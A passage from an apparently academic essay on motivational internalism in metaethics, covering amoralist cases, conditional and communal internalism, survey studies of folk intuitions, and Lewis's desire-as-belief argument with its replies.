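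Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, tries to resolve this deadlock with a non-moral example. She says externalists assume that a person who applies a moral word to the right things understands it. But Tyler Burge describes a man, whom Bromwich calls Albert, who can pick out sofas as well as anyone but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if people sat on them. Albert uses the word "sofa" correctly without understanding what a sofa is. So even if an amoralist applies "wrong" correctly, that doesn't show that she understands it.

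Bromwich is right that correct use doesn't guarantee understanding. However, Albert reveals his lack of understanding by saying strange things about sofas, while Patrick might say nothing strange about morality. Bromwich grants this difference and says she uses Albert only to undermine the externalist's assumption. Her argument therefore removes some of the evidence that amoralists understand what they say, but we would need a further reason to think that they don't.

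The example of the meat-eater makes both replies harder to believe. She avoids lying because she judges it wrong, and she seems to mean the same thing when she calls eating meat wrong. It would be odd if she understood the word when she applied it to lying but not when she applied it to eating meat.

### True by definition

These replies can make it look as if internalists have defined "moral judgement" so that Patrick doesn't count as making one. In one respect this is no objection, since most internalists offer their view as a claim about the concept of a moral judgement, and such a claim is supposed to be true because of what the concept is. But it matters a great deal what sort of truth the internalists' claim would be.

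Björklund and colleagues explain this with an analogy from Jon Tresan. By the definition he has in mind, a planet must orbit a star because we don't call anything a planet unless it does, not because some special nature forces it into orbit. Internalism might be true in the same way. Perhaps a moral judgement is an ordinary belief that we call a moral judgement only if motivation accompanies it.

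If a passing star threw Neptune out of the solar system, Neptune would stop being a planet on this definition, but it would still be the same ball of gas and ice. Likewise, Patrick could have a belief with the same content as Virginia's, based on the same evidence, and we would only be refusing to give it the same name. If internalism is true in this way, we can't use it to predict whether someone's thoughts about right and wrong will influence what she does, because we'd have to find out whether they influence her before we knew whether to call them judgements.

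John Mumm proposes a compromise, which Sharadin (2015) describes in a review of the collection *Motivational Internalism*. In his view, moral judgements serve to coordinate what people do and feel, partly by expressing attitudes such as blame and guilt. An amoralist's judgements don't serve that purpose, so Mumm counts them as genuine but second-class. This seems a fair description of what is odd about Patrick, and it grants externalists their claim that a genuine judgement can occur without motivation.

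### Listlessness and conditional internalism

Tired and unhappy people are more common than people like Patrick. Michael Stocker wrote in 1979 about a politician who in his youth cared about suffering around the world and worked to relieve it. Now he cares only about his family and close friends. He knows that he could still do a lot for others but no longer wants to. Stocker presents this as a typical course of life.

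Mele describes a bereaved woman who has lost all motivation to help her uncle, a condition he calls listlessness. It would be cruel, and probably false, to say that she never believed she ought to help or that she has forgotten what "ought" means.

It's less clear whether real depression ever does this. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund (2013) discuss Michael Cholbi's argument that depression typically doesn't remove people's motivation to act on their moral judgements. They reply that, if internalism is a claim about concepts, it's enough that depression could conceivably remove it.

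The politician's case is also open to doubt. He might have stopped believing he ought to help, or he might think he has done his share, as Stocker himself noticed. Dreier finds it easy to imagine a man who says he is no longer interested in doing good, but hard to imagine one who wouldn't make even a small effort to do it.

Many internalists have responded to such cases by adding a condition. Björklund and colleagues give the general form:

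Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, then she has some motivation to do it *if she is C*.

Condition C might be that the person is psychologically normal, practically rational, or able to see what is morally at stake. Mele's woman plausibly meets none of these conditions while she grieves, so she is no longer a counterexample.

The danger is that C will mean only "in a condition in which her judgements motivate her". As Lillehammer mentions, every externalist accepts that a person who judges an action right is motivated to do it unless she isn't, so a conditional internalist has to claim more than this.

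Patrick's case shows how hard it is to specify the condition in conditional internalism. If being normal means being free of a list of disorders such as depression and apathy, he may well be normal, in which case conditional internalism is false. If it means being moved by one's moral judgements as most people are, he isn't normal, but the condition then assumes the conclusion. Rationality raises the same problem. Patrick could be consistent, well informed and good at choosing means to his ends. He would then be irrational only if rationality includes wanting to do what one judges right.

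Smith can avoid this problem. He takes moral judgements to be beliefs about what a fully rational version of oneself would want, so he can say that Patrick is incoherent and not just unmotivated. This makes conditional internalism a substantial claim, but only for people who accept his account of what moral judgements are about. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still defends a similar theory of value, though he now thinks that the way he argued for it in his earlier book does not work.

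Lillehammer makes a different objection, that Smith's principle implies it is always irrational not to be motivated by one's moral judgement, however bad the judgement is. If Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn Jim in but feels no inclination to do so, he is irrational on Smith's view. Lillehammer proposes instead that someone who isn't motivated to do what she judges right is irrational only if she also has a reason to do it, a claim an externalist can accept.

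Nick Zangwill, whose argument Sharadin also describes, thinks that conditional internalists are wrong to attribute differences in moral motivation to how well people reason. Mercenaries are indifferent to some of what they believe morality demands, and the simplest explanation is that they want different things from the rest of us. He compares an internalist who insists that mercenaries must care deep down to a first-year student who insists that everyone is selfish deep down.

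The listed conditions do little to explain the meat-eater's lack of motivation, because she isn't depressed or confused and her other moral judgements do move her. Kate Manne's version of conditional internalism might explain it better. According to Sharadin, Manne thinks that a person's judgement about what she ought to do motivates her provided that she takes the right practical stance towards herself, as an active participant in making moral judgements. A person could presumably take that stance when voting and drop it at dinner. But unless we can tell which stance she has taken without looking at her motivation, this version also faces the charge of triviality.

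### Deferred and communal internalism

Other internalists deny that each judgement has to come with its own motivation. Björklund and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with two people who both say that a life of service is good. One used to live by this but now cares only about herself. It seems natural to say that she still has her old opinion but has lost her motivation. The other has never cared about anyone else, and it is much less natural to say that he really thinks a life of service is good.

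Deferred internalists conclude that an unmotivated judgement needs the right connection to motivated ones. They disagree about where those have to be:

- Simon Blackburn discusses Milton's Satan, who has turned against the good but was once moved by it. The motivated judgements here are the same agent's, at an earlier time.
- Dreier accepts either a past in which the person was motivated or a link between her judgements and a practice in which moral judgements often motivate.
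- Tresan looks to the community. A belief counts as a moral belief only if beliefs with that content come with motivation among the people the believer lives with.
- Matthew Bedke thinks that moral judgements have the function of producing action. Something can have a function and never perform it, as a defective heart has the function of pumping blood.

The communal versions draw on a thought experiment about a whole society. Its members sort actions into "right" and "wrong" much as we do, but none of them has ever felt any inclination to do what they call right. These people seem to have no morality, only a strange system of classification. Some externalists reply that they can imagine amoralists without supposing that anyone else is motivated. Bedke suspects that they are supposing this without noticing it.

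All of these views allow a single agent to make a value judgement without being motivated by it. On Blackburn's version, someone who was once motivated can make a sincere judgement today and be completely indifferent. On Tresan's, she can be indifferent all her life, as long as her neighbours aren't. Patrick is then no problem for Tresan's view, because Virginia and people like her are motivated.

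The same concession covers the meat-eater. Her judgement that she shouldn't order the steak is closely connected to judgements that do move her, including the one she acts on when she votes. A deferred internalist can therefore accept her as she appears to be. But he can't use his theory to predict whether any particular judgement will influence her, which is what someone dining with her would want to know.

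### What people say about Anna

Much of the argument so far has relied on what seems natural to say about invented people, and philosophers' theories may influence what seems natural to them. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked people with little or no philosophical training what they would say about such people.

Strandberg and Björklund gave six short scenarios to 176 people in Sweden, nearly all of them students. In the simplest, a woman called Anna watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is "not motivated at all, not to any extent" to give money. Strandberg and Björklund asked whether it could be the case that Anna thinks she is morally required to give, and 76 per cent of those who answered said yes. The figure was 79 per cent when the scenario added that Anna was mentally healthy, 79 per cent when she was deeply depressed, 60 per cent when she was apathetic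 and 42 per cent when she was a psychopath.

Conditional internalists hold that moral judgements must motivate anyone in good mental health. If participants shared this view, they should have accepted that an unmotivated Anna makes a moral judgement when she is depressed, but not when she is healthy. They accepted both equally often. The low figure for psychopaths doesn't clearly support internalism either, because participants may have thought that a person with no empathy can't make moral judgements, whatever her motivation.

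In a follow-up study, the researchers described a society in which nobody is ever motivated to do anything they classify as morally required. Of the participants, 81 per cent said that its members could still think they were morally required to do these things. This result is a problem for communal internalists, who regard such a society as their best case.

A weakness of the study is its use of the word "could". Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, point out that people might say no merely because they find something unlikely, not impossible. But this would make more people seem to be internalists, so it doesn't explain why so few did.

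Björnsson and colleagues asked instead what Anna actually believes, and got different answers. They first repeated a study by Shaun Nichols, in which 85 per cent of 26 students said that a psychopathic killer really understood that hurting people was wrong. When they used the same wording with 93 online participants, only 48 per cent said so.

They then wrote a better story. Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, 20 dollars will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong". Yet she has not "even the slightest impulse or desire" to take it, and tells the cashier that she doesn't care which phone she gets. Since the left phone costs no more, even a tiny motivation should have been enough to make her choose it. In the basic version, Anna is a psychopath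 who lacks empathy.

The researchers varied the reason for her indifference and asked different participants whether she "understands", "believes" or "herself thinks" that it is wrong not to choose the left phone. The table gives the percentage of participants who said yes. Between 33 and 88 people answered each question.

| Anna's situation | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
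| Prefers the other phone, struggles and feels guilty | 85 | 80 | not asked |
| Listless after a personal crisis | 81 | 70 | not asked |
| Psychopath | 76 | 46 | 49 |
| Indifferent for no stated reason | 55 | 36 | not asked |
| Calls things wrong only because others do | 51 | 45 | 20 |

In the first row, Anna has some motivation and acts against it, and most people say that she believes she is doing wrong. When she has no motivation and nothing explains why, only about a third say she believes this. When listlessness explains it, the share falls in between. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that moral judgements come with motivation, and make allowances when something has evidently interfered. This fits some forms of conditional internalism well, but some of the differences are uncertain, such as the one between 46 and 36 per cent, which was not statistically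 significant.

The last row tests Hare's reply directly. For "believes", the psychopath and the Anna who merely follows other people's usage have almost identical figures. Björnsson and colleagues infer that people who say the psychopath believes it's wrong may not mean that she makes a genuine moral judgement.

The "herself thinks" column suggests otherwise. About half of the participants said that the psychopath herself thinks it's wrong, but only a fifth said this of the Anna who copies others. Many people therefore seem to distinguish an amoralist from someone who speaks in inverted commas, and are willing to say that the amoralist holds the view as her own.

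The "no" answers are also open to interpretation. An externalist expects moral judgements to come with motivation nearly always, so might doubt that Anna believes what she says. The statement that she classifies the act as wrong is meant to prevent this doubt. But the story puts "morally wrong" in quotation marks and describes her as classifying actions "using expressions", which could easily lead readers to think that she is only using the words. Strandberg and Björklund's participants were asked what was possible, while these participants were asked what was actually the case, so people could consistently answer yes to one question and no to the other.

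### Two senses of belief

Buckwalter and Turri's *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* suggests that the conflicting answers come from an ambiguity in "belief". A person has what the paper calls a thin belief if she represents something as true and stores it as information. A thick belief requires something more, such as emotionally endorsing it or acting as if it mattered. If philosophers have been talking about different kinds of belief, internalists could be right about thick beliefs and externalists about thin ones.

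To test this, the researchers wrote stories about people who had lost their motivation. They modelled one on Stocker's politician. In another, Michael, who works in a sandwich shop, starts lying about his overtime after his boss passes him over for promotion. He remembers all the reasons for being honest but "no longer has any motivation to be honest". The researchers tested for thick belief by asking "Does Michael believe that he ought to…?" and for thin belief by asking "At least on some level, does Michael think that he ought to…?" The four experiments had 164, 169, 123 and 80 participants, a few of whom failed the comprehension checks.

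| Story | Said yes to "believe" (%) | Said yes to "at least on some level… think" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Politician who stopped caring about the poor | 60 | 78 |
| Same, but he won't help even at almost no cost | 46 | 69 |
| Politician who never cared about the poor | 0 | 6 |
| Worker who lies about his overtime | 17 | 76 |
| Same, and he knows of no moral reason to lie | 16 | 55 |
| Copy editor who stops correcting comma splices | 65 | 87 |

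The case of the politician who never cared is an important control because it shows that people don't automatically agree with whatever follows the words "at least on some level". Correcting commas isn't a moral duty, so if the same pattern appears in the copy editor's case, it may have more to do with how people talk about belief than with anything specific to morality.

The two questions differ in more than one way, though. One uses "believe" and the other "think", and only the second includes "at least on some level". Björnsson and colleagues found almost no difference between "believes" and "herself thinks" when they asked about the psychopath. This suggests the extra phrase may explain much of the difference in people's answers. It encourages people to count a faint or half-forgotten opinion, which isn't quite what externalists mean by a sincere judgement.

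Buckwalter and Turri also noticed that the gap was much larger for the liar than for the first politician. They tentatively suggest that a person can do his share of helping the poor and then stop, whereas years of honesty don't entitle anyone to start lying. If participants thought the politician had already done enough, his lack of motivation now would not be evidence against internalism. The same worry applies to Strandberg and Björklund's study, where every scenario is about giving to the hungry.

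Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the dispute between internalists and externalists is merely verbal. That may be true of some of it. If thick belief includes acting as if something mattered, then thick moral beliefs influence action by definition. But distinguishing thick from thin belief can't settle whether a thin belief that something is wrong can move a person without help from a separate desire, or whether it can do so in some parts of her life and not in others.

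### Predicting what someone will do

Eggers tried to avoid words like "believe" and "motivation". He asked about 120 students at three German universities to predict what an imaginary person, M, would do. M sincerely thinks that it's wrong to lie, and he can press one of two buttons. If he presses A, the inhabitants of a distant planet will be honest with each other, and if he presses B, many of them will repeatedly lie. He will never live there, nobody will find out what he did, and he feels no compassion for other people.

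Over 80 per cent said that M would press A. Fewer than 13 per cent said that he would be unable to decide, which Eggers regards as the externalist answer. In three other versions, M had never thought about morality before, so that students would have less reason to assume he had a standing desire to do right. Between 59 and 83 per cent still predicted that he would press A.

The design is clever, because M's options are equally easy for him and even a very weak motivation would affect his choice. But the students only had to say what he *will* do, and an externalist would make the same prediction, since she thinks that most people have some desire to do right. Nothing in the scenario establishes that M lacks this desire. His having no previous interest in morality makes it less likely, but doesn't rule it out. The supposed externalist answer is also odd, because someone who doesn't care which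 button he presses can still press one, just as Anna can walk out with either phone.

Eggers thinks that most people's concept of a moral judgement requires motivation but some people's doesn't. If so, there may be no single concept for internalists and externalists to be right about. Smith now also allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he imagined in 1994, when he argued that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently must be mistaken about the concepts they themselves used.

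Surveys can show that a philosopher is wrong to say that nobody, or everybody, would call Anna's state a moral belief. Participants disagreed about whether Anna believes that she is doing wrong, but their answers can't show whether a real person could think what she thinks and feel nothing. To find that out, researchers have to study people who seem to make moral judgements without being motivated to act on them.

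## Valuing and desiring in decision theory

Someone might hope to prove the unrestricted claim from decision theory. In the standard theory, a rational agent has a single ranking of all her options, including dinners, votes and investments. If her value judgements help determine that ranking, it is hard to see how they could influence her vote but not her choice of dinner.

### Two readings of preference

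Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. An economist would explain this by saying that he prefers to drink coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office doesn't. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) use this example to introduce a dispute about what such explanations mean. On the behavioural reading, a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose. On the mental reading, it is a real mental state that helps explain the person's choices, much as electrons explain the trails that physicists see in cloud chambers.

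On the behavioural reading, a valuation is a preference only if it would show in some choice. Suppose a vegetarian dish costs the same as the steak and the meat-eater likes it just as much, but she still picks the steak as readily as ever. She then has a preference for animal welfare laws but none for sparing animals at dinner. On this reading, it is trivially true that all her preferences influence her choices, but she still sincerely says that eating meat is wrong. A behaviourist who replies that this judgement isn't a preference leaves open whether it must influence her. If he instead insists that any real value judgement is a preference, he makes the unrestricted claim true by definition.

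On the mental reading, a person can have a preference that her choices don't reveal, because other preferences outweigh it or because she never gets the chance to act on it. A shopper's ten-cent concern for hens can be real even if the price of eggs outweighs it every time. But Dietrich and List say the role of preferences is to motivate action. If the meat-eater's judgement gives her no inclination at all at dinner, it doesn't play that role there. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether someone could have a judgement like that, and the mental reading doesn't settle their disagreement.

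The unrestricted claim needs something like the mental reading, because it is about what moves people and not only what they pick. Dietrich and List discuss an example from Amartya Sen. A host offers his guest a large, a medium and a small apple, and the guest takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are available, he takes the small one. He seems to have no consistent ranking of apples, but he may just be too polite to take the biggest. Or he might want his host's approval, which would lead to the same choices.

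Similarly, if the meat-eater ordered a curry while dining with vegetarian friends, she might be acting on her judgement or only being polite. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are one theory. Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Their answer seems right, and we could find out more about the meat-eater by asking her or seeing what she orders when she eats alone.

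### One ranking for every domain

The single ranking comes from two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both, in which case she is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C. An agent who satisfies both axioms can put all her options in one order, with ties allowed. She can't keep separate orders for food and ethics if she has to weigh a steak dinner against a smaller bill and an unharmed cow.

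However, a single ranking doesn't have to reflect all of a person's value judgements. Someone who ranks every option by how much money it brings her satisfies both axioms. She might also judge some of those options wrong, but the axioms don't require her to rank them lower, because they only constrain how her preferences relate to one another.

Many philosophers also doubt that a rational person needs complete preferences. Their reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is that rationality applies to the judgements a person actually has and doesn't oblige her to have one about every pair of options. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a version of the standard theory of choice under risk that doesn't assume completeness.

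Suppose a diner likes lentil curry exactly as much as steak. She thinks avoiding meat is worth between two and eight dollars, but can't be more precise. If the curry costs one dollar more than the steak, she prefers the curry. If it costs nine dollars more, she prefers the steak. If it costs five dollars more, she has no preference, but she isn't indifferent either. If she were indifferent, taking a dollar off the steak would make her prefer the steak. But she still couldn't rank the two, because the curry would then cost six dollars more, which is within her range.

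A single utility function can't represent the diner's preferences. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok show in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms. The diner's set would have one function for each amount between two and eight dollars, and she would prefer one option to another only if every function ranked it higher.

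She gives some weight to animals, since she orders the curry when it costs a dollar more than the steak. When it costs five dollars more, her preferences don't determine which dish she should order. She might then order steak out of habit, and someone who saw her choose only at that price might wrongly conclude that she gives animals no weight. Such gaps in preferences can hide a judgement's influence across a range of prices without removing it. They don't explain the meat-eater, who is no more likely to order the vegetarian dish when it costs nothing extra.

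Most decision theorists who allow gaps still require that a person could fill them without violating transitivity. The diner could do so by settling on any figure in her range. She could also settle on one figure for restaurants and a different one for supermarkets, so this requirement doesn't make her treat all domains alike.

### Adding up parts and leaving one out

A utility function can be made of separate parts and still give each part a say everywhere. Suppose again that an agent adds up money and avoided harm,

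U = m + wh

but that each unit of harm now counts for three dollars (w = 3). She'll pay one dollar to avoid a unit of harm, whether she does it by voting or by ordering a different dish. The harm term makes no difference when she chooses between two films, but only because neither film harms any animals. Her judgement about harm doesn't bear on that choice, so the unrestricted claim doesn't cover it.

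Now suppose that another agent's score is

U = m + dwh

where d is 1 when she votes and 0 when she orders dinner. She'll also pay a dollar to avoid a unit of harm by voting. At dinner she won't pay a cent, and if the two dishes cost the same and taste equally good, she doesn't care which she gets. Her valuation of harm is silent in that domain, as the meat-eater's appears to be.

This agent can still have a complete and transitive ranking if the description of each option includes whether she is voting or ordering. Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who doesn't mind agony if it will come on a future Tuesday, can have one too. Her ranking has odd results, though. She would vote to take steak off tonight's menu even if that cost her two dollars, but at dinner she doesn't care whether she avoids the same harm for free.

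She hasn't violated either axiom. To call her irrational, we would need a further principle, such as that the same harm must count equally however she brings it about. We could also refuse to treat voting and ordering as different options when their results are the same, but then the criticism would rest on that refusal and not on the axioms. The proof of the unrestricted claim therefore fails unless we add something that ties an agent's preferences to her judgements.

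### Lewis's argument

One way to connect valuing and desiring is to say that a rational person desires things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. David Lewis tried to refute this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988).

Lewis begins with a university department that must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is a friend of yours and easy to work with. Meane is neither, but is a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe that appointing Meane would be good. It looks as if a belief has moved you against everything you desire. Lewis accepts the Humean theory of motivation, so he answers that you also desire to hire the best candidate. He calls this desire "cold" and your desire to work with Neiss "warm", but says that cold desires can move people too.

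An opponent could agree that you have the cold desire and say that your belief rationally requires it. To make this precise, let C(A) be your credence in a proposition A, let A° be the proposition that A is good, and let V(A) be how strongly you desire A on a scale from 0 to 1. The desire-as-belief thesis is that, for every A and every rational agent,

V(A) = C(A°).

If you are 70 per cent confident that Meane's appointment would be good, you should desire it to degree 0.7. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) stress in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that this claim is only about rational people. It therefore resembles conditional internalism, but it specifies exactly how much desire should go with each degree of belief.

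The simplest version of Lewis's proof is in his sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996), and uses two assumptions about learning that A is true. One is the usual Bayesian rule that your new credence in any proposition X should be C(X | A), your old credence in X given A. The other, called invariance, is that learning A doesn't change V(A), how desirable A is. Lewis took V(A) to be an average of the values of the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is given A, and learning A doesn't change those weights.

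After you learn A, the thesis requires your desire for A to equal C(A° | A). Before, it had to equal C(A°). Since invariance keeps the desire the same,

C(A°) = C(A° | A).

In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent. Supposing that Meane gets the job can't make you any more or less confident that the appointment would be good. This must hold for every set of credences a rational person could have, including those she reaches by learning new things.

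This rule is easy to break. Suppose you don't know whether Meane got the job or whether it would be good if Meane did, and you think the four possible combinations are equally likely. A trustworthy colleague then tells you that Meane got the job, or that it would be good if Meane did, or both. You rule out the combination in which neither is true and divide your credence equally among the other three.

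| | Before the hint | After the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane doesn't get it, and it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence that the appointment is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence that it is good, given that Meane gets the job | 1/2 | 1/2 |

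After the hint, you should desire the appointment to degree 2/3. If you then hear that Meane got the job, you should desire it to degree 1/2. But invariance rules out any change. Lewis thought we couldn't give up Bayesian updating, so he rejected the thesis except in trivial cases, such as when you are already certain of everything relevant. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), by Horacio Arló-Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi, reaches a similar negative result.

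### Changing the equation

Huw Price suggested a small repair in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). He proposed that a rational person's desire for A should match her credence that A is good *given A*:

V(A) = C(A° | A).

You would then desire Meane's appointment to degree 1/2 before the hint, after it and after hearing the result. Learning A can't change a credence that is already conditional on A, so the contradiction disappears.

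Lewis replied in 1996 that Price's equation can be rewritten as

V(A) = C(G | A)

where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He called this view desire by necessity and made no attempt to refute it. His complaint was that it is the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs his reasoning. If G is the same for everyone, rational people who start with the same credences and get the same evidence must desire the same things. Lewis wanted to refute a more modest opponent, who ties each person's desires to her beliefs but allows two such people to want different things. Campbell thinks that Price could answer by letting G differ from person to person.

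Lewis's complaint matters less for whether judgements must motivate. If desire by necessity is true, a rational person's beliefs about what is good determine her desires in every domain, whether or not other rational people share those desires. A defender of the unrestricted claim for rational agents could accept desire by necessity.

Campbell also argues that the original thesis survives. In his view, people who accept it must treat their credence that A is good as a disguised conditional credence, the credence that something good happens given A. The four combinations in the table would then misdescribe how A and "A is good" are related. Lewis could have answered with his earlier result that no proposition's credence can systematically match a conditional credence. Campbell says this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that philosophers dispute it.

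John Broome thought that Lewis had chosen the wrong equation to begin with. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it:

V(A) = Σ g × C(G_g | A)

Here G_g is the proposition that the world is good to degree g. If you think hiring Meane has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a world worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of leading to one worth 5, you should desire it to degree 8. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans can accept this and still disagree about whether people's desires are what ultimately make a world good.

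Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case that shows why degrees of goodness are needed. Your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat. You are almost certain, say 95 per cent, that saving Ann would be good, so on Lewis's equation you desire to save her to degree 0.95. You find saving both of them about twice as desirable, but the equation doesn't let you desire that to degree 1.9, because no credence is higher than 1. If six friends had fallen in and you cared about them equally, the equation would imply that you couldn't be more than one-sixth confident that saving any particular one would be good. Broome's equation avoids this problem, because it lets you be nearly certain that saving Ann is good and that saving both is much better.

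A strong objection to Lewis's equation, independent of his proof, is that it confuses how sure a person is that something is good with how good she thinks it is. Someone may be certain that breaking a trivial promise is slightly bad, and only fairly confident that eating meat is very bad. It would be strange if rationality required her to care more about the promise.

Broome's equation may have problems of its own. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that the equation and desire by necessity can both hold alongside three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

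### Questioning the other assumptions

The colleague's hint is unusual evidence because it combines a fact about who got the job with a claim about value. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the contradiction disappears if we keep facts and values separate. They describe each possible world by its facts and its values, and suppose that a person's credence in any combination is her credence in the facts multiplied by her credence in the values. Learning a plain fact then never changes her beliefs about what is good, so her desires can equal those beliefs without violating invariance.

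But people often learn about value from facts. If you hear that several sensible colleagues voted for Meane, you may become more confident that the appointment is good. Bradley and List accept that facts and values aren't always separate in this way. But they think invariance is no longer plausible when the two are correlated, because then it isn't surprising if learning that A is true changes how you evaluate A.

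Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance more generally. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, desirability is usually interpreted as how welcome some news would be. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that you'll survive the day, and the news that you won't would be worth −99. The news that you will is then worth only +1, so that the probability-weighted average is zero. Once you are certain of surviving, the news is worth nothing. The relative likelihoods of the different ways of surviving haven't changed, but their values have shifted to keep the neutral point at zero.

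If we keep Lewis's equation and drop invariance for this reason, your credence that surviving is good must change merely because you become certain you will survive. Bradley and Stefánsson reply to a worry like this by saying that only the numbers change, and the ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay the same. That is a good defence of the desirability scale but is less convincing for credences, since learning that you will survive is no reason to become less confident that surviving is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reject Lewis's equation anyway because of the Ann and Bob case, and defend Broome's by letting the worlds that count as good to a given degree change as a person learns.

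Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek explored whether the thesis does better in causal decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if she made A true rather than how likely things are given A. Bradley and Stefánsson use Newcomb's problem to show that invariance fails here too. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and another containing a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. If you are 50 per cent confident that the million is there, taking both boxes has an expected value of 501,000 dollars. Once you learn that you will take both, you become almost sure that the closed box is empty, and the expected value falls to just over a thousand dollars. Lewis's proof therefore doesn't refute a causal version of the thesis, although the Ann and Bob case still refutes any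 version with only two grades of goodness.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, find a different gap in the proof. Lewis assumed that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after you learn something. But if calling something good means that you approve of it, or if what is right for you depends on your own credences, that proposition can change when your credences do, possibly in just the way needed to keep belief and desire equal.

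Lewis had considered this possibility and thought it gave his opponents too easy a victory. Critics also say that such views make disagreement impossible, because if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we can both be right. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who take themselves to be similar will treat a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has gone wrong. But the approval version, at least, gives internalists little help with the meat-eater. If "eating meat is bad" meant "I disapprove of eating meat", she might simply be mistaken about her own attitudes, whereas most internalists want to say something about people who have made a moral judgement.

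### How much the proof rules out

Hájek and Pettit warn that internalists are no safer if they weaken the equation to near-equality or proportionality, because its two sides can move far apart. Suppose your credence is 1 per cent in A and 10 per cent in "A is good", and the two are independent. If you then learn that at least one of them is true, your credence that A is good rises to about 92 per cent, but your credence that A is good given A is still 10 per cent. The strength of your desire for A can't be close to both figures. If desire is always a fixed multiple of credence, invariance again requires the two credences to be equal.

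But the usual form of internalism requires only that someone have some motivation towards A, however small, whether her credence that A is good is 60 per cent or 92. V(A) also measures how much she desires A overall, so it can be low even if her judgement gives her some motivation towards A. Lewis's proof therefore doesn't threaten this form of internalism, though it would threaten the claim that desire must match belief in strength, which some internalists might want to make about an ideally rational person.

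The proof doesn't support the restricted claim either. Lewis needs only one proposition to derive his contradiction, and it can be about anything. Suppose desire had to equal belief only when someone was thinking about lying. A hint of the form "either he lied or it would be good if he did" would still produce the contradiction, so limiting the exact equation to one domain doesn't make it any safer.

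## Whether the connection can hold for some subjects of judgement only

Perhaps judgements must motivate when they are about some subjects, such as right and wrong, but needn't when they are about others. If the meat-eater also thinks the restaurant's curtains are ugly, nobody will be surprised when she does nothing about them. Internalists have mostly discussed moral judgements, and they exclude quite a few of those from their claim too.

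### Moral judgements that internalists leave out

Vigani (2016), in *Moral Judgments and Motivation*, points out that "I ought to do this" and "doing this is right" can be different judgements, and that people make many other kinds as well. Philosophers often switch between the first two as if they were equally motivating. The table lists the main kinds of judgement that Vigani or Faraci and McPherson distinguish from a person's verdict about what she herself ought to do now.

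| Kind of judgement | Example | Can the speaker act on it now? |
|---|---|---|
| About another person's act | Mark David Chapman was wrong to kill John Lennon | No |
| About one's own past | I should have been more patient yesterday | Only by making amends |
| About an imagined case | It would be right to push the man off the footbridge | No |
| About one's own character | I ought to be more courageous | Only indirectly |
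| About a type of act | It is right to help the poor | If an occasion arises |
| About a virtue that an act would show | It would be generous of me to give | Yes |
| About what is admirable but not required | It would be good of me to give away half my salary | Yes |

Under Vigani's "circumstances requirement", a moral judgement can necessarily motivate someone only if it connects with her own situation. In the footbridge version of the runaway-trolley case, for example, pushing a large man to his death would save five other people. A student who decides in class that pushing him is right isn't facing that choice, so Vigani finds it plausible that the judgement alone won't motivate her.

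This is a good reason to exclude the first three kinds, and excluding them doesn't weaken the unrestricted claim, which covers only judgements that bear on the agent's options. But internalists could use it to exclude too many judgements. For example, the judgement that farmers are wrong to cage hens is about other people, but it still bears on which eggs a shopper should buy.

The last two kinds can't be left out for the same reason, because the speaker could act on them straight away. The unrestricted claim covers judgements that something is good as well as judgements that it is required, so it is false if she can sincerely think it would be good to give away half her salary and feel no inclination to do so. Leaving these judgements out is therefore a real concession, but it doesn't help with the meat-eater, because it separates mild judgements from strict ones, and people can make either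 sort about any subject. It gives us no reason to expect "I ought not to do this" to motivate someone when it is about lying but not when it is about eating steak.

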